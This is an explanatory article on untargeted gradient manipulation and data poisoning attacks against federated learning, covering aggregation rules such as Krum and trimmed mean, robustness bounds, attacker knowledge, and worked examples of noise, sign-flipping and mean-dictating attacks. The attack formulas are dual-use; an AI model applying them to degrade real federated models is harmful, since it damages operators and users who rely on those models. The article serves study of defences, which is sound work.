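# Gradient manipulation attacks that lower the accuracy of a federated model

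## How federated training combines client updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. A central server holds the model, and clients such as phones, hospitals or banks train it on their own data and send back only the resulting change. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because people's photos and typed messages make good training data, but people would rather not upload them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

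The server receives only the messages that clients send. Because their data and training stay private, it cannot directly check that a client computed its message honestly. In a gradient manipulation attack, a malicious client alters its message before sending it, and the shared model learns more slowly, stalls or fails. Theorists call such a client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and skewed local data as causes of Byzantine behavior, alongside deliberate attack.

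### One training round

Training runs in rounds, often hundreds of them, and every round has the same four steps.

1. The server chooses $n$ clients and sends each of them the current global model, a list of $d$ numbers (the weights) written $w_t$.
2. Each client trains that model on its own data.
3. Each client sends the server an update.
4. The server combines the $n$ updates into one with an aggregation rule, applies the result to $w_t$ and so obtains $w_{t+1}$.

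What the update contains depends on the algorithm, and for that one needs the idea of a gradient. A loss function $F(w)$ measures how wrong a model with weights $w$ is on some set of data. Its gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight:

$$\nabla F(w) = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_d}\right)$$

Each entry of the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight alone increases. Training therefore moves the weights in the opposite direction, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla F(w)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For a model with a single weight and the loss $(w-3)^2$, the gradient at $w = 1$ is $-4$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight moves to 1.4, closer to the best value of 3.

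In the simplest federated algorithm, FedSGD, each client $k$ computes one gradient $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$ on its own data and sends it. The server takes one step with the average,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{s_k}{s}\, g_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$ and $s$ is the total. This costs one exchange of messages per step, and phones have slow connections. McMahan and colleagues therefore proposed FedAvg, in which each client takes many steps on its own before it reports. A client with 600 examples that goes through them five times in batches of ten takes 300 steps between two messages. It ends up with its own weights $w^k$, and the server averages these. Because the server already knows $w_t$, the client can equally well send the difference $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$, and the server computes

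$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{s_k}{s}\, \Delta_k.$$

In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues, FedAvg cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with FedSGD.

The server subtracts gradients, which point towards higher loss, but adds weight changes, which point towards lower loss. If a client takes only one step on all its data, then $\Delta_k = -\eta g_k$ and the two algorithms are equivalent. After 300 steps, the weight change is no longer a multiple of the gradient at $w_t$, though much of the literature still calls it a "gradient". A third algorithm, FedOpt, multiplies the averaged weight change by a separate server learning rate. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, sets that rate to 1, which makes the arithmetic the same as FedAvg's when every client is weighted equally.

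### Which clients, and whose data

If all the training examples were dealt out to the clients at random, each client's loss $F_k$ would equal the overall loss on average, and honest updates would differ only by chance. This is the IID (independent and identically distributed) case. Real clients rarely have IID data. One person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts, so $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss. McMahan and colleagues call this the non-IID setting and regard it as a defining feature of federated learning. Honest updates lie further apart in this setting, so a server that tries to detect attacks by looking for unusual updates will find some that come from honest clients with unusual data. Most robust aggregation methods nevertheless assume IID data, as Sagar, Li and colleagues note in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*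 (2023).

In cross-device systems, the clients are phones or similar devices, numbering from a few thousand to billions. The server selects a small fraction of them for each round, so a malicious phone may not be selected for a long time. Cross-silo systems have at most about a hundred clients, usually organisations such as banks, and all of them take part in every round.

### The aggregation rules

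From here on, $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the updates from the $n$ clients in one round, whether gradients or weight changes, and $f$ is the number of those clients that are malicious. The rules below count each client once, regardless of the size of its dataset.

The **mean** is the ordinary average:

$$\text{Mean}(g_1,\dots,g_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

It is cheap and accurate when everyone is honest, but it offers no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, a longer version of their conference paper, proved that one malicious client can make the mean come out as any vector $U$ it likes. It sends $nU$ minus the sum of all the other updates, and the others cancel. The same goes for every weighted average in which each client has a non-zero weight. (The exact trick requires knowing the other updates, but a client that knows nothing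 can still drag the mean a long way by sending something enormous.)

A natural fix is for the server to choose the single update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This withstands one malicious client but fails against two that cooperate. One sends a vector distant enough to pull the mean of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other sends a vector at that shifted mean, which the server then selects.

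**Krum**, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed instead, leaves the remote vectors out of the sum. Every client gets a score,

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $g_i$. The server keeps the single update with the lowest score and throws the rest away. The guarantee needs $2f + 2 < n$, so tolerating one malicious client takes at least five clients. The server also has to supply $f$, which it does not know and must guess.

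Published versions of Krum differ slightly. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) discards the $f$ furthest updates instead of the original's $f+1$, so each sum includes one more neighbour. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, also use the larger neighbourhood and treat it as the same rule, although the worked example below will show that the two are not quite equivalent.

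**Multi-Krum** keeps $m$ updates and averages them:

$$\text{MultiKrum}_m = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in M} g_i$$

In the original Multi-Krum procedure, the server runs Krum, sets the selected update aside, and repeats this on the remaining updates until the set $M$ has $m$ members. This multiplies the computation by $m$. Blanchard and colleagues mentioned a faster alternative, scoring every update once and taking the $m$ with the lowest scores, but left open whether it was safe. Nine years later, Bareilles and colleagues adopt this one-pass version and claim the first proof that it is robust. Practitioners were already using Multi-Krum without that proof, and generally prefer it to Krum.

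In a test without any attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 clients and non-IID data. Averaging the client updates gave 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Krum's accuracy was low because it keeps one client's update per round, which discards nearly all the honest updates along with any malicious ones.

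The other two rules treat each weight separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define the **coordinate-wise median** as the vector whose $k$-th entry is the ordinary median of the clients' $k$-th entries:

$$\text{Median}(g_1,\dots,g_n)_k = \text{med}\{g_{1,k}, \dots, g_{n,k}\}$$

For the **trimmed mean**, the server sorts the $n$ values for each weight, drops a fraction $\beta$ of them at each end and averages what is left. If $U_k$ denotes the values that survive,

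$$\text{TrimmedMean}(g_1,\dots,g_n)_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x, \qquad 0 \le \beta < \tfrac12.$$

Papers on attacks usually trim by count, removing $f$ values from each end, which is equivalent to setting $\beta = f/n$. Under both the median and the trimmed mean, a client's value may be dropped for one weight and kept for the next, and the combined vector may be one that no client sent. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the trimmed mean reached 86.6% accuracy, level with the plain mean, and the median reached 84.2%.

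There are other approaches, norm clipping among them, which shrinks any update whose length exceeds a set limit.

### Five clients and one weight

Suppose the model has a single weight and five clients ($n = 5$) send the gradients 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 10. The last client is malicious ($f = 1$). Ideally, the server would recover 1.15, the average of the four honest gradients.

Krum scores each client by summing the squared distances to its $n-f-2 = 2$ nearest neighbours. The client that sent 1.0 has neighbours at distances 0.1 and 0.2, so its score is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. The others score 0.10 (for 0.9), 0.13 (for 1.2), 0.34 (for 1.5) and about 150 (for 10).

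| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | adds all five, divides by five | 2.92 |
| Krum | keeps the update with the lowest score | 1.0 |
| Median | takes the middle value | 1.2 |
| Trimmed mean | drops 0.9 and 10, averages the other three | 1.23 |

If the malicious client sends 1,000 instead of 10, the mean rises to about 201 and nothing else in the table changes. The median and the trimmed mean depend on the rank of extreme values, not their size. Krum's choice does depend on distances, but the honest clients' sums never include the distance to the malicious value.

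With the larger neighbourhood of three, the scores for 1.0 and 1.2 become 0.30 and 0.22, and Krum returns 1.2. So two researchers who both say they used Krum could get different models from the same updates.

The robust rules limit the malicious client's influence but don't eliminate it. A very low number from the client puts the median at 1.0 and the trimmed mean at 1.03, while a very high one puts them at 1.2 and 1.23.

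### How much a robust rule promises

Bareilles and colleagues make the ceiling exact with a robustness coefficient:

$$\kappa^*(F) = \sup \frac{\lVert F(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \bar g_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert g_i - \bar g_S \rVert^2}$$

Here $F$ is the aggregation rule, $S$ is any group of $n-f$ clients that might be the honest ones, and $\bar g_S$ is the average of their updates. The numerator is the rule's squared error, and the denominator is the spread of the honest clients' updates. The supremum is the worst case over all possible updates and all such groups. A rule counts as robust if its coefficient is finite, and the mean's coefficient is infinite.

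No rule can bring the coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, which is one third with 50 clients, 10 of them malicious. In that case, under the paper's formulas, Krum's coefficient is between 1.5 and about 7.8, and Multi-Krum's with $m = 40$ is between about 1.3 and 4.4. Multi-Krum has the better guarantee, but because the ranges overlap, we can't conclude from them that it is safer than Krum here.

What seems to me the more important feature of the definition is the denominator.

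The error that a robust rule allows grows with the disagreement among honest clients. A malicious client can therefore introduce much more error without breaking the rule's guarantee when honest clients have non-IID data and scattered updates than when they nearly agree.

Yin and colleagues prove a limit of a similar kind. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ clients is malicious and each client holds $s$ examples. Then, at least for well-behaved (strongly convex) losses and up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

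$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}.$$

Recruiting more clients shrinks the second term. It does nothing for the first if the malicious share stays the same.

### What an attacker controls and knows

The theory assumes a very powerful attacker. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, malicious clients know the aggregation rule, see the vectors that the other clients propose, and coordinate their own, though they cannot compromise the server. Few real attackers would have all these abilities, but a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against any weaker one. An attack is more worrying when it requires less, so papers that propose attacks benefit from assuming a weaker attacker, and their assumptions vary.

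Attacks vary in the number $f$ of malicious clients and in whether those clients collude. Experiments on untargeted attacks have commonly made 20 to 50% of the clients malicious, far more than deployed systems are likely to face. Malicious clients under one owner can pool their data and agree on what to send. This helps them considerably against distance-based rules, because two identical updates have distance zero between them, which lowers the Krum score of both.

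An attacker who cannot see the honest clients' updates can still estimate them. The malicious clients first train honestly on their own data, treat the results as a sample of what honest clients will send, and build the malicious update from that sample. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) uses this method in its partial-knowledge scenario. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the malicious clients' data resemble the honest clients' data.

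Labels for an attacker's knowledge often don't make clear whether it includes the aggregation rule. *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (2021) uses "partial knowledge" for an attacker who knows the rule but sees only the malicious clients' data and models. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), which studies clients that add noise to their reports for privacy, uses the same term for an attacker who knows how many honest clients there are but not what they sent. A claim that an attack works with partial knowledge is therefore hard to interpret without the paper's definition. Zhang and colleagues instead record whether each attack needs the training data, control of the training process, the honest updates, the other malicious updates or the server's defence.

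Every attacker who alters updates directly has at least the global model, since the server sends it to each client it selects.

### Aims and means

An untargeted attack is meant to lower accuracy on all inputs, while a targeted attack is meant to cause particular errors. The best-known targeted attack is the backdoor, where the model behaves normally until an input carries a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign. The two aims require different behaviour from the attacker, because a backdoor works best if overall accuracy stays high and nobody notices the attack.

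In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly and can put in any numbers the server's format allows. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, for instance by swapping labels, and the client's ordinary software computes the update from that data. Sagar and colleagues regard data poisoning as a subset of model poisoning, because bad data lead to a bad update. But some updates an attacker could write can't be produced by any training data. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the function $\max(x, y)$ as an example. Its slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data will produce a slope of 7, but a client that writes its own update can report 7.

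Poisoning the model is harder than poisoning the data because the attacker has to break into the device, take over the training software, and keep control of it as it changes. A data poisoner only has to control what the device records. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore expect model poisoners to control fewer clients than data poisoners, but expect each of those clients to be capable of more harm.

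### Measuring attack impact

The usual measure of an untargeted attack is the accuracy that it costs:

$$\text{attack impact} = \text{accuracy without the attack} - \text{accuracy under the attack}$$

Researchers train the model twice, once with the attack and once without, using the same data, clients and aggregation rule. They then test both models on examples that neither has seen. If accuracy is 85% without the attack and 78% with it, the attack's impact is 7 percentage points.

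Both runs have to use the same aggregation rule, or the figure mixes the damage done by the attacker with the accuracy lost to the defence. That loss can be large under Krum, which starts from 46.9% on the CIFAR-10 task above, compared with about 87% under the mean. Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10%, so an attack that reduces the model to guessing has an impact of about 37 points under Krum and about 77 under the mean. Impact should be reported with the starting accuracy, because Krum's smaller figure doesn't make it the better choice when both models are useless after the attack.

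An operator of a real system cannot make this calculation, because there is no attack-free run to compare with. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85% without the attack, and will assume that 80% is the best its data allow.

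## Manipulated gradients and poisoned data

Surveys of federated learning often call these attacks "gradient manipulation". Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, use the term for altering a client's gradients to degrade the global model. They class it as model poisoning, alongside "training objective manipulation", in which the client changes its loss function. Moore, Imteaj and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Secure and Private Federated Learning Using Blockchain*, define a "gradient manipulation attack" in nearly the same way. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Linkage on Security, Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*, describe an adversary who manipulates updates before they reach the server, but don't give the attack a specific name.

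It is hard to say who coined the term "gradient manipulation". One candidate is Jere, Farnan and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks on Federated Learning*, which IEEE Security & Privacy published online in December 2020 and in print in 2021. But the abstract, which describes a taxonomy of recent attacks and a case for more robust threat modelling, doesn't contain the phrase. Hallaji and colleagues cite the taxonomy on other points, such as treating data poisoning as a kind of model poisoning. For gradient manipulation they cite *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), by Kairouz and colleagues, and Moore and colleagues cite no source. The definition is therefore best credited to the surveys that state it.

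*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also uses "gradient manipulation" to mean reconstructing clients' private data from the gradients they share, which threatens privacy but doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. The term is still used for attacks that lower accuracy. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), which has "strategic gradient manipulation" in its subtitle, is about clients that stop the global model from learning.

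### What poisoned data do to gradients

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, measured how gradients change under attack, but not in federated learning. In their setting, one trainer holds all the data and computes every gradient. The attacker can only add bad examples, known as poisons, to the training set, either before training starts or when the trainer updates a finished model. Hong and colleagues write in their conclusion that poisoning attacks "manipulate gradients computed during training", but the attacker in their setting can do this only by adding poisons, not by altering gradients directly. They mention attacks on the updates in federated learning and put them out of scope.

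Their measurements use FashionMNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. For each pass through the data (an epoch) they averaged the gradients from the poisons into one vector $g_p$ and those from the clean examples into another, $g_c$, and compared the two by length and direction:

$$\text{length ratio} = \frac{\lVert g_p \rVert}{\lVert g_c \rVert}, \qquad \cos(g_p, g_c) = \frac{g_p \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_p \rVert\,\lVert g_c \rVert}$$

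The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed.

Hong and colleagues made two types of poison. For **feature collision**, they laid a picture of a coat over a picture of a dress and kept the label "dress", which contradicts what the model learns from clean pictures of coats. They added 100 such pictures to 10,800 clean ones and trained a linear classifier to tell dresses from coats. They also further trained a small neural network, which had already learned all ten classes, with the same 100 poisons. For **feature insertion**, they put a white square in the top-left corner of 1% of the training pictures, labelled them all "coat", and again further trained the already trained network. This creates a backdoor, a new pattern that conflicts very little with what the model has already learned.

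| Poison | Model | Length ratio | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | linear, from scratch | high | below 0 |
| Feature collision | network, trained further | higher still | below 0, nearing −1 as the coat gets stronger |
| Feature insertion | network, trained further | high at first, near 0 by the end | near 0 by the end |

A small calculation shows why a wrong label has this effect. Suppose that a linear classifier gives a picture $x$ the probability $p$ of being a dress. Under the usual logistic loss, the gradient for that picture is $(p - y)\,x$, where $y$ is 1 if the label is "dress" and 0 if it is "coat". If the picture is a coat that the model classifies well, with $p = 0.05$, the gradient is $0.05x$ with the correct label and $-0.95x$ with the wrong one. The two gradients point in opposite directions, and the one from the wrong label is 19 times as long. If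 the model can't yet tell which of the two it is ($p = 0.5$), they are equally long. So poisons stand out more in a model that has already learned the clean data, as Hong and colleagues found. Gradients averaged over many different pictures are not exactly opposed, so their cosine similarity doesn't reach −1.

The ratio is near zero at the end of the insertion experiment for a similar reason. Once the network has learned that a white square means "coat", the patched pictures no longer produce much of a gradient.

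Hong and colleagues claim that all poisoning attacks produce long and differently oriented gradients, but their evidence for this is limited. The lengths and directions listed in their overview of published attacks are what they expect based on these three set-ups, and they later measured gradients for only a few of the attacks. They also note that untargeted data poisoning had worked mostly on simple linear models. An earlier attempt on neural networks lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

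### Gradient shaping and its test

Hong and colleagues propose defending against data poisoning with **gradient shaping**, their term for any mechanism that reduces the differences in length and direction between gradients before the model uses them. Most other defences try to find and delete the poisoned data, which requires assumptions about what it looks like. Gradient shaping leaves the data unchanged and requires no detection, and in principle it would also work against attacks not yet invented.

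To test the idea they borrowed a tool from privacy research. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) limits how much the model can reveal about any single training example by limiting how much that example can influence it. It treats the gradient $g$ of each example in two steps:

$$\bar g = \frac{g}{\max(1, \lVert g \rVert / C)}, \qquad \tilde g = \bar g + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

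The first step clips each gradient to a maximum length, the clipping norm $C$. If $C = 4$, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to length 4 and one of length 3 stays the same. The second step adds Gaussian noise, whose size depends on the noise multiplier $\sigma$. DP-Adam applies the same two steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Hong and colleagues weren't concerned with whether their settings protected privacy, and many of the settings gave only trivial guarantees.

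Clipping changes a gradient's length but not its direction, and random noise doesn't tend to turn a poisoned gradient towards the clean ones. So DP-SGD mainly provides the half of gradient shaping that concerns length. It improves the direction of the combined step only to the extent that it makes the poisoned gradients contribute less to that step.

The untargeted test used the linear dress-or-coat classifier, trained with DP-Adam. Hong and colleagues measured the damage as a relative accuracy drop,

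$$\text{relative accuracy drop} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{poisoned accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}},$$

which differs from attack impact because it divides by the starting accuracy. For a model that would have reached 90%, a relative drop of 0.028 is a loss of about 2.5 percentage points. They counted poisons relative to the clean examples, too, so "40% poison" means 4,320 poisons on top of 10,800 clean pictures, or about 29% of the mixture.

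The experiments used two attacks. Random label flipping gives clean pictures the wrong label. The stronger attack, from Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), computes poisoned examples that maximise the model's loss.

| Attack, with 40% poison | Drop without clipping | Drop with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | 0.028 | 0.011 (limit 4.0) |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | 0.178 | 0.217 (limit 2.0) |

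Label flipping did little damage, and clipping removed more than half of it. The other attack did serious harm. Clipping limits between 4.0 and 8.0 did not reduce that harm, and a limit of 2.0 made it worse. Combining noise with a clipping limit of 4.0 did not help against either attack, and it increased the loss under label flipping.

Hong and colleagues examined the poisons to find out why. Of the 4,320 in the Steinhardt attack, 3,970 were copies of one coat picture, and the other 350 were pictures of two types of dress. The classifier first learned a boundary that separated these few points, then adjusted it only slightly for the clean pictures. It ended up over 90% accurate on the poisons and below 80% on the clean training data. Under label flipping, the poisons were spread out much like the clean pictures, and the classifier fit the clean majority.

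The length ratios fit this account. With a limit of 4.0, the average ratio fell from 2.527 to 2.221 under label flipping but rose from 2.497 to 3.645 under the Steinhardt attack. A likely reason is that identical poisons give identical gradients, which add up without cancelling, while clean gradients point in various directions and partly cancel. Clipping each gradient separately does nothing about that. (Hong and colleagues read the higher ratio as a sign that the poisons had *less* influence on the clipped model. That doesn't follow from a ratio of poison to clean that went up, and it is hard to square with an accuracy that didn't recover.)

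The experiments with targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants one particular example misclassified, support the same conclusion. On a dataset of shopping records, a clipping limit of 0.1 cut the success rate of a single poison from about 47% to 9%. With several poisons, the success rate stayed above 94% at every limit, though the average number of poisons needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43. Noise could also stop this attack, but only by making the model nearly useless. The setting that lowered the success rate to about 7% had a relative accuracy drop of 0.748.

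### Length and direction as the attacker's choice

In federated learning, a malicious client can choose the length and direction of its update, which were by-products of bad data in the experiments of Hong and colleagues. Let $\bar g$ be the client's estimate of the average honest update. If it sends $-c\,\bar g$ for any positive $c$, the cosine similarity to $\bar g$ is −1 and the length ratio is $c$. It can also send an update of ordinary length at a modest angle to the honest ones, and some attacks do this to avoid detection.

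The defence, DP-SGD, transfers to federated learning less well than the diagnosis does. It clips each example's gradient inside the training loop, which the attacker controls on a malicious client. The server can only clip the whole update it receives, which limits the update's length but not its direction. The experiment with several poisons suggests that capping each contribution forces the attacker to use more malicious clients, but that an attacker with enough of them still succeeds.

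Hong and colleagues call the Steinhardt attack strong but unrealistic, because no natural dataset contains 3,970 copies of the same picture of a coat. A trainer who can look at the data would notice them. The objection is much weaker in federated learning, where the server can't see the data. A malicious client could train on thousands of copies of one picture, and the server would receive only the resulting update.

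The measurements also depended on knowing which examples were poisons, which let Hong and colleagues average the poisons' gradients separately. A server doesn't have this information, and an honest client with unusual data may send a long, opposed update for the same reason that a mislabelled coat produces one.

### When bad data can do the work of a bad update

A client that writes its own update can send vectors that no training data would produce, such as the slope of 7 in the example from Shejwalkar and colleagues. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain conditions, this freedom doesn't change where training ends up.

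Their setting is personalised federated learning, in which every client $i$ keeps a model $\theta_i$ of its own next to the global model $w$. Training looks for the values that minimise

$$\sum_i L_i(\theta_i, D_i) + \sum_i R(w, \theta_i).$$

The term $L_i$ measures how badly client $i$'s model $\theta_i$ fits its data $D_i$, and $R$ penalizes distance from the global model $w$, for instance $\lambda \lVert w - \theta_i \rVert^2$. Each client sends the server the gradient of its penalty with respect to $w$, which pulls the global model towards the client's own. As $\lambda$ grows, the clients' models get closer to the global one and the setting approaches ordinary federated learning.

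The theorem concerns an attacker who controls one client and wants the global model to arrive at some target $v$. Take the other clients' data as given. Then a gradient attack that converges and brings the global model to $v$ exists if and only if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a dataset that puts the global model within $\varepsilon$ of $v$ when the malicious client trains on it exactly as the rules prescribe. The conditions are:

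- Every loss $L_i$ is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima to get stuck in.
- The penalty is $\lambda\lVert w-\theta_i\rVert^2$, $\lambda\lVert w-\theta_i\rVert$ or a smoothed version of the latter. (The proof covers any continuous penalty that grows without limit as the two models move apart.)
- The learning rate is constant.
- The gradients that the malicious client sends settle down to a limit.
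- The system has a property that Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning. If a client labels enough data with some model, then with high probability its local model comes out as close to that model as desired, whatever the other clients send.

The proof turns a gradient attack into bad data by way of an intermediate step, a fake local model. Suppose that the malicious client's gradients settle at $g_\infty$ while the global model settles at $v$. With the squared penalty, a client whose local model is

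$$\theta = v - \frac{g_\infty}{2\lambda}$$

would honestly send $g_\infty$ at that point, so the attacker can replace the stream of made-up gradients with this one fixed model. It then labels a large dataset with the fake model. By local PAC* learning, ordinary training on that dataset recovers the fake model almost exactly, and the global model ends up almost exactly at $v$. In the other direction, a client that trains on bad data is already sending a sequence of gradients, and a gradient attacker can send the same ones.

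A model with a single weight is enough to show how this works. With five clients and $\lambda = \tfrac12$, each client sends $w - \theta_i$. The four honest clients have so much data that their own models stay at 1, and the attacker wants the global model at 3. At 3, the honest gradients add up to $4 \times (3-1) = 8$, so training stops there only if the malicious client sends −8, which is what a client with $\theta = 11$ would send. The attacker therefore labels its data with a model whose weight is 11 and then follows the training protocol. The global model settles at 3, the mean of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11.

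This is consistent with the slope of 7, because the theorem is about the end point of training, and individual updates along the way may still be ones that no dataset could have produced. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who sends fresh random noise every round or tries to make the weights grow without limit, because training doesn't converge in those cases.

Deep neural networks mostly don't satisfy local PAC* learning either. Swapping two neurons in a layer changes the network's weights but not its function, so there is no single set of weights behind the data to recover. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove the property for linear and logistic regression, with losses summed rather than averaged over the examples. They argue that the theory essentially applies to a deep network if all the layers except the last are fixed. To carry out the data attack on such a network, the attacker would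 have to generate inputs that the fixed layers turn into vectors the attacker has chosen.

Even where the equivalence holds, the fake dataset may need extreme values or many points. In linear regression with the squared penalty, one data point can move the global model to any target, but with $N$ clients its input must grow in proportion to $N$ and its label in proportion to $N^2$. Farhadkhani and colleagues concede that basic outlier detection could flag such a point. The attacker can spread the same effect over inputs of normal size, but then needs a number of them proportional to $N^2$.

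To show that such attacks work in practice, they built a gradient attack that needs very little information. In each round, the malicious client works out what everyone else sent in the previous one. It divides the last change in the global model by the learning rate $\eta$ and subtracts its own contribution:

$$\hat g = \frac{w_{t-1} - w_t}{\eta} - g^{\text{own}}_{t-1}$$

The malicious client then assumes that the others will send the same gradients again and, under the squared penalty, sends $(w_t - v)/\eta - \hat g$, which would move the global model to $v$ in one step. The experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with one malicious client and ten honest ones holding 6,000 images each. The target model labels every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, so it is always wrong. The attack took control of the global model under the squared penalty but failed under the unsquared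 one.

The two terms differ in how much influence they allow a single client. The gradient of $\lambda\lVert w-\theta_i\rVert^2$ grows with the distance between the two models, so an update of any length is possible. The gradient of $\lambda\lVert w-\theta_i\rVert$ never exceeds $\lambda$ in length, so the server can discard any longer update as impossible.

Because of the equivalence, limits proved for arbitrary malicious updates also apply to clients that only poison their data. If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, no algorithm in this setting can guarantee that the global model's distance from the average of the honest clients' models will be less than $f/(n-f)$ times the largest distance between any two of those models. With 10 malicious clients among 50, this limit is a quarter of that largest distance.

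Checking that clients run the right software would stop a client in federated learning from inventing its updates. But a data poisoner could hand over its whole dataset and prove that it had done every computation correctly. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that in fields without a clear ground truth, such as content moderation, the poisoner could also insist that its data express a sincere opinion, and a server that discarded the data as outliers might be silencing a minority.

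## Random noise and reversed gradients

The crudest attacks on a federated model take one line of arithmetic each, and the attacker doesn't have to know what the other clients send. A malicious client can send random numbers, or it can train honestly and send the result backwards. Zhang and colleagues write the **Gaussian noise attack** as

$$g_{\text{mal}} = z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

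so that every entry of the update is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero. A larger $\sigma$ makes the attack stronger. They write **sign flipping** as

$$g_{\text{mal}} = -\lambda g,$$

where $g$ is the update that the client would honestly have sent and $\lambda$ is a positive number. With $\lambda = 1$ the client only reverses its update. With $\lambda > 1$ it also enlarges it, which makes the attack a **scaled reversal**.

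Other papers use the same names for slightly different attacks. In *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022), the reversed update keeps its original length, and the noise attacker adds noise to its honest gradient instead of replacing it. *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker that replaces its update with noise drawn from the same distribution as its local model before the attack. This keeps the noise at a plausible size, which limits the harm it can do.

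### One client can dictate any weighted average

The proof by Blanchard and colleagues that one client can control the mean covers every linear rule, meaning every rule of the form

$$F(g_1, \dots, g_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i g_i$$

with fixed non-zero weights $a_i$. Let client $n$ be malicious, and let $U$ be the vector it wants the server to end up with. If it knows the other updates, it sends

$$g_n = \frac{1}{a_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} a_i g_i\right).$$

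When the server computes the weighted sum, the honest clients' terms cancel and only $U$ remains. The server could prevent this by setting $a_n$ to zero, but it would first have to identify the malicious client.

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single weight. Nine honest clients send 1, and the attacker wants a mean of −1. The ten updates must add up to −10 and the honest ones add up to 9, so the attacker sends −19. With 999 honest clients, it would have to send −1,999. The attacker can therefore still set the mean when there are more honest clients, but it has to send an update of larger magnitude.

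An attacker who has to guess loses precision but keeps most of its control. If it estimates the honest average $\bar g$ as $\hat g$ and uses the same formula, the mean comes out as

$$U + \frac{n-1}{n}\,(\bar g - \hat g).$$

If the attacker guesses 0.8 in the example instead of 1, it sends −17.2 and the mean is −0.82, which still moves the model the wrong way.

### When a reversal turns training round

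An attacker that only reverses its update achieves much less. If nine clients send 1 and the tenth sends −1, the mean is 0.8. If the tenth client sent nothing, the mean would be 0.9, because in the model of Blanchard and colleagues the server counts a missing update as zero.

In general, let $f$ of the $n$ clients send $-\lambda \bar g$. The mean is then

$$\frac{(n-f)\,\bar g - f\lambda \bar g}{n} = \frac{n - f - \lambda f}{n}\;\bar g,$$

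and it points backwards exactly when

$$\lambda > \frac{n-f}{f}.$$

To outweigh the honest updates, one malicious client among ten has to enlarge its reversed update more than ninefold. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, each has to enlarge its update more than fourfold. If half are malicious, reversing their updates without enlarging them is enough to cancel the honest updates.

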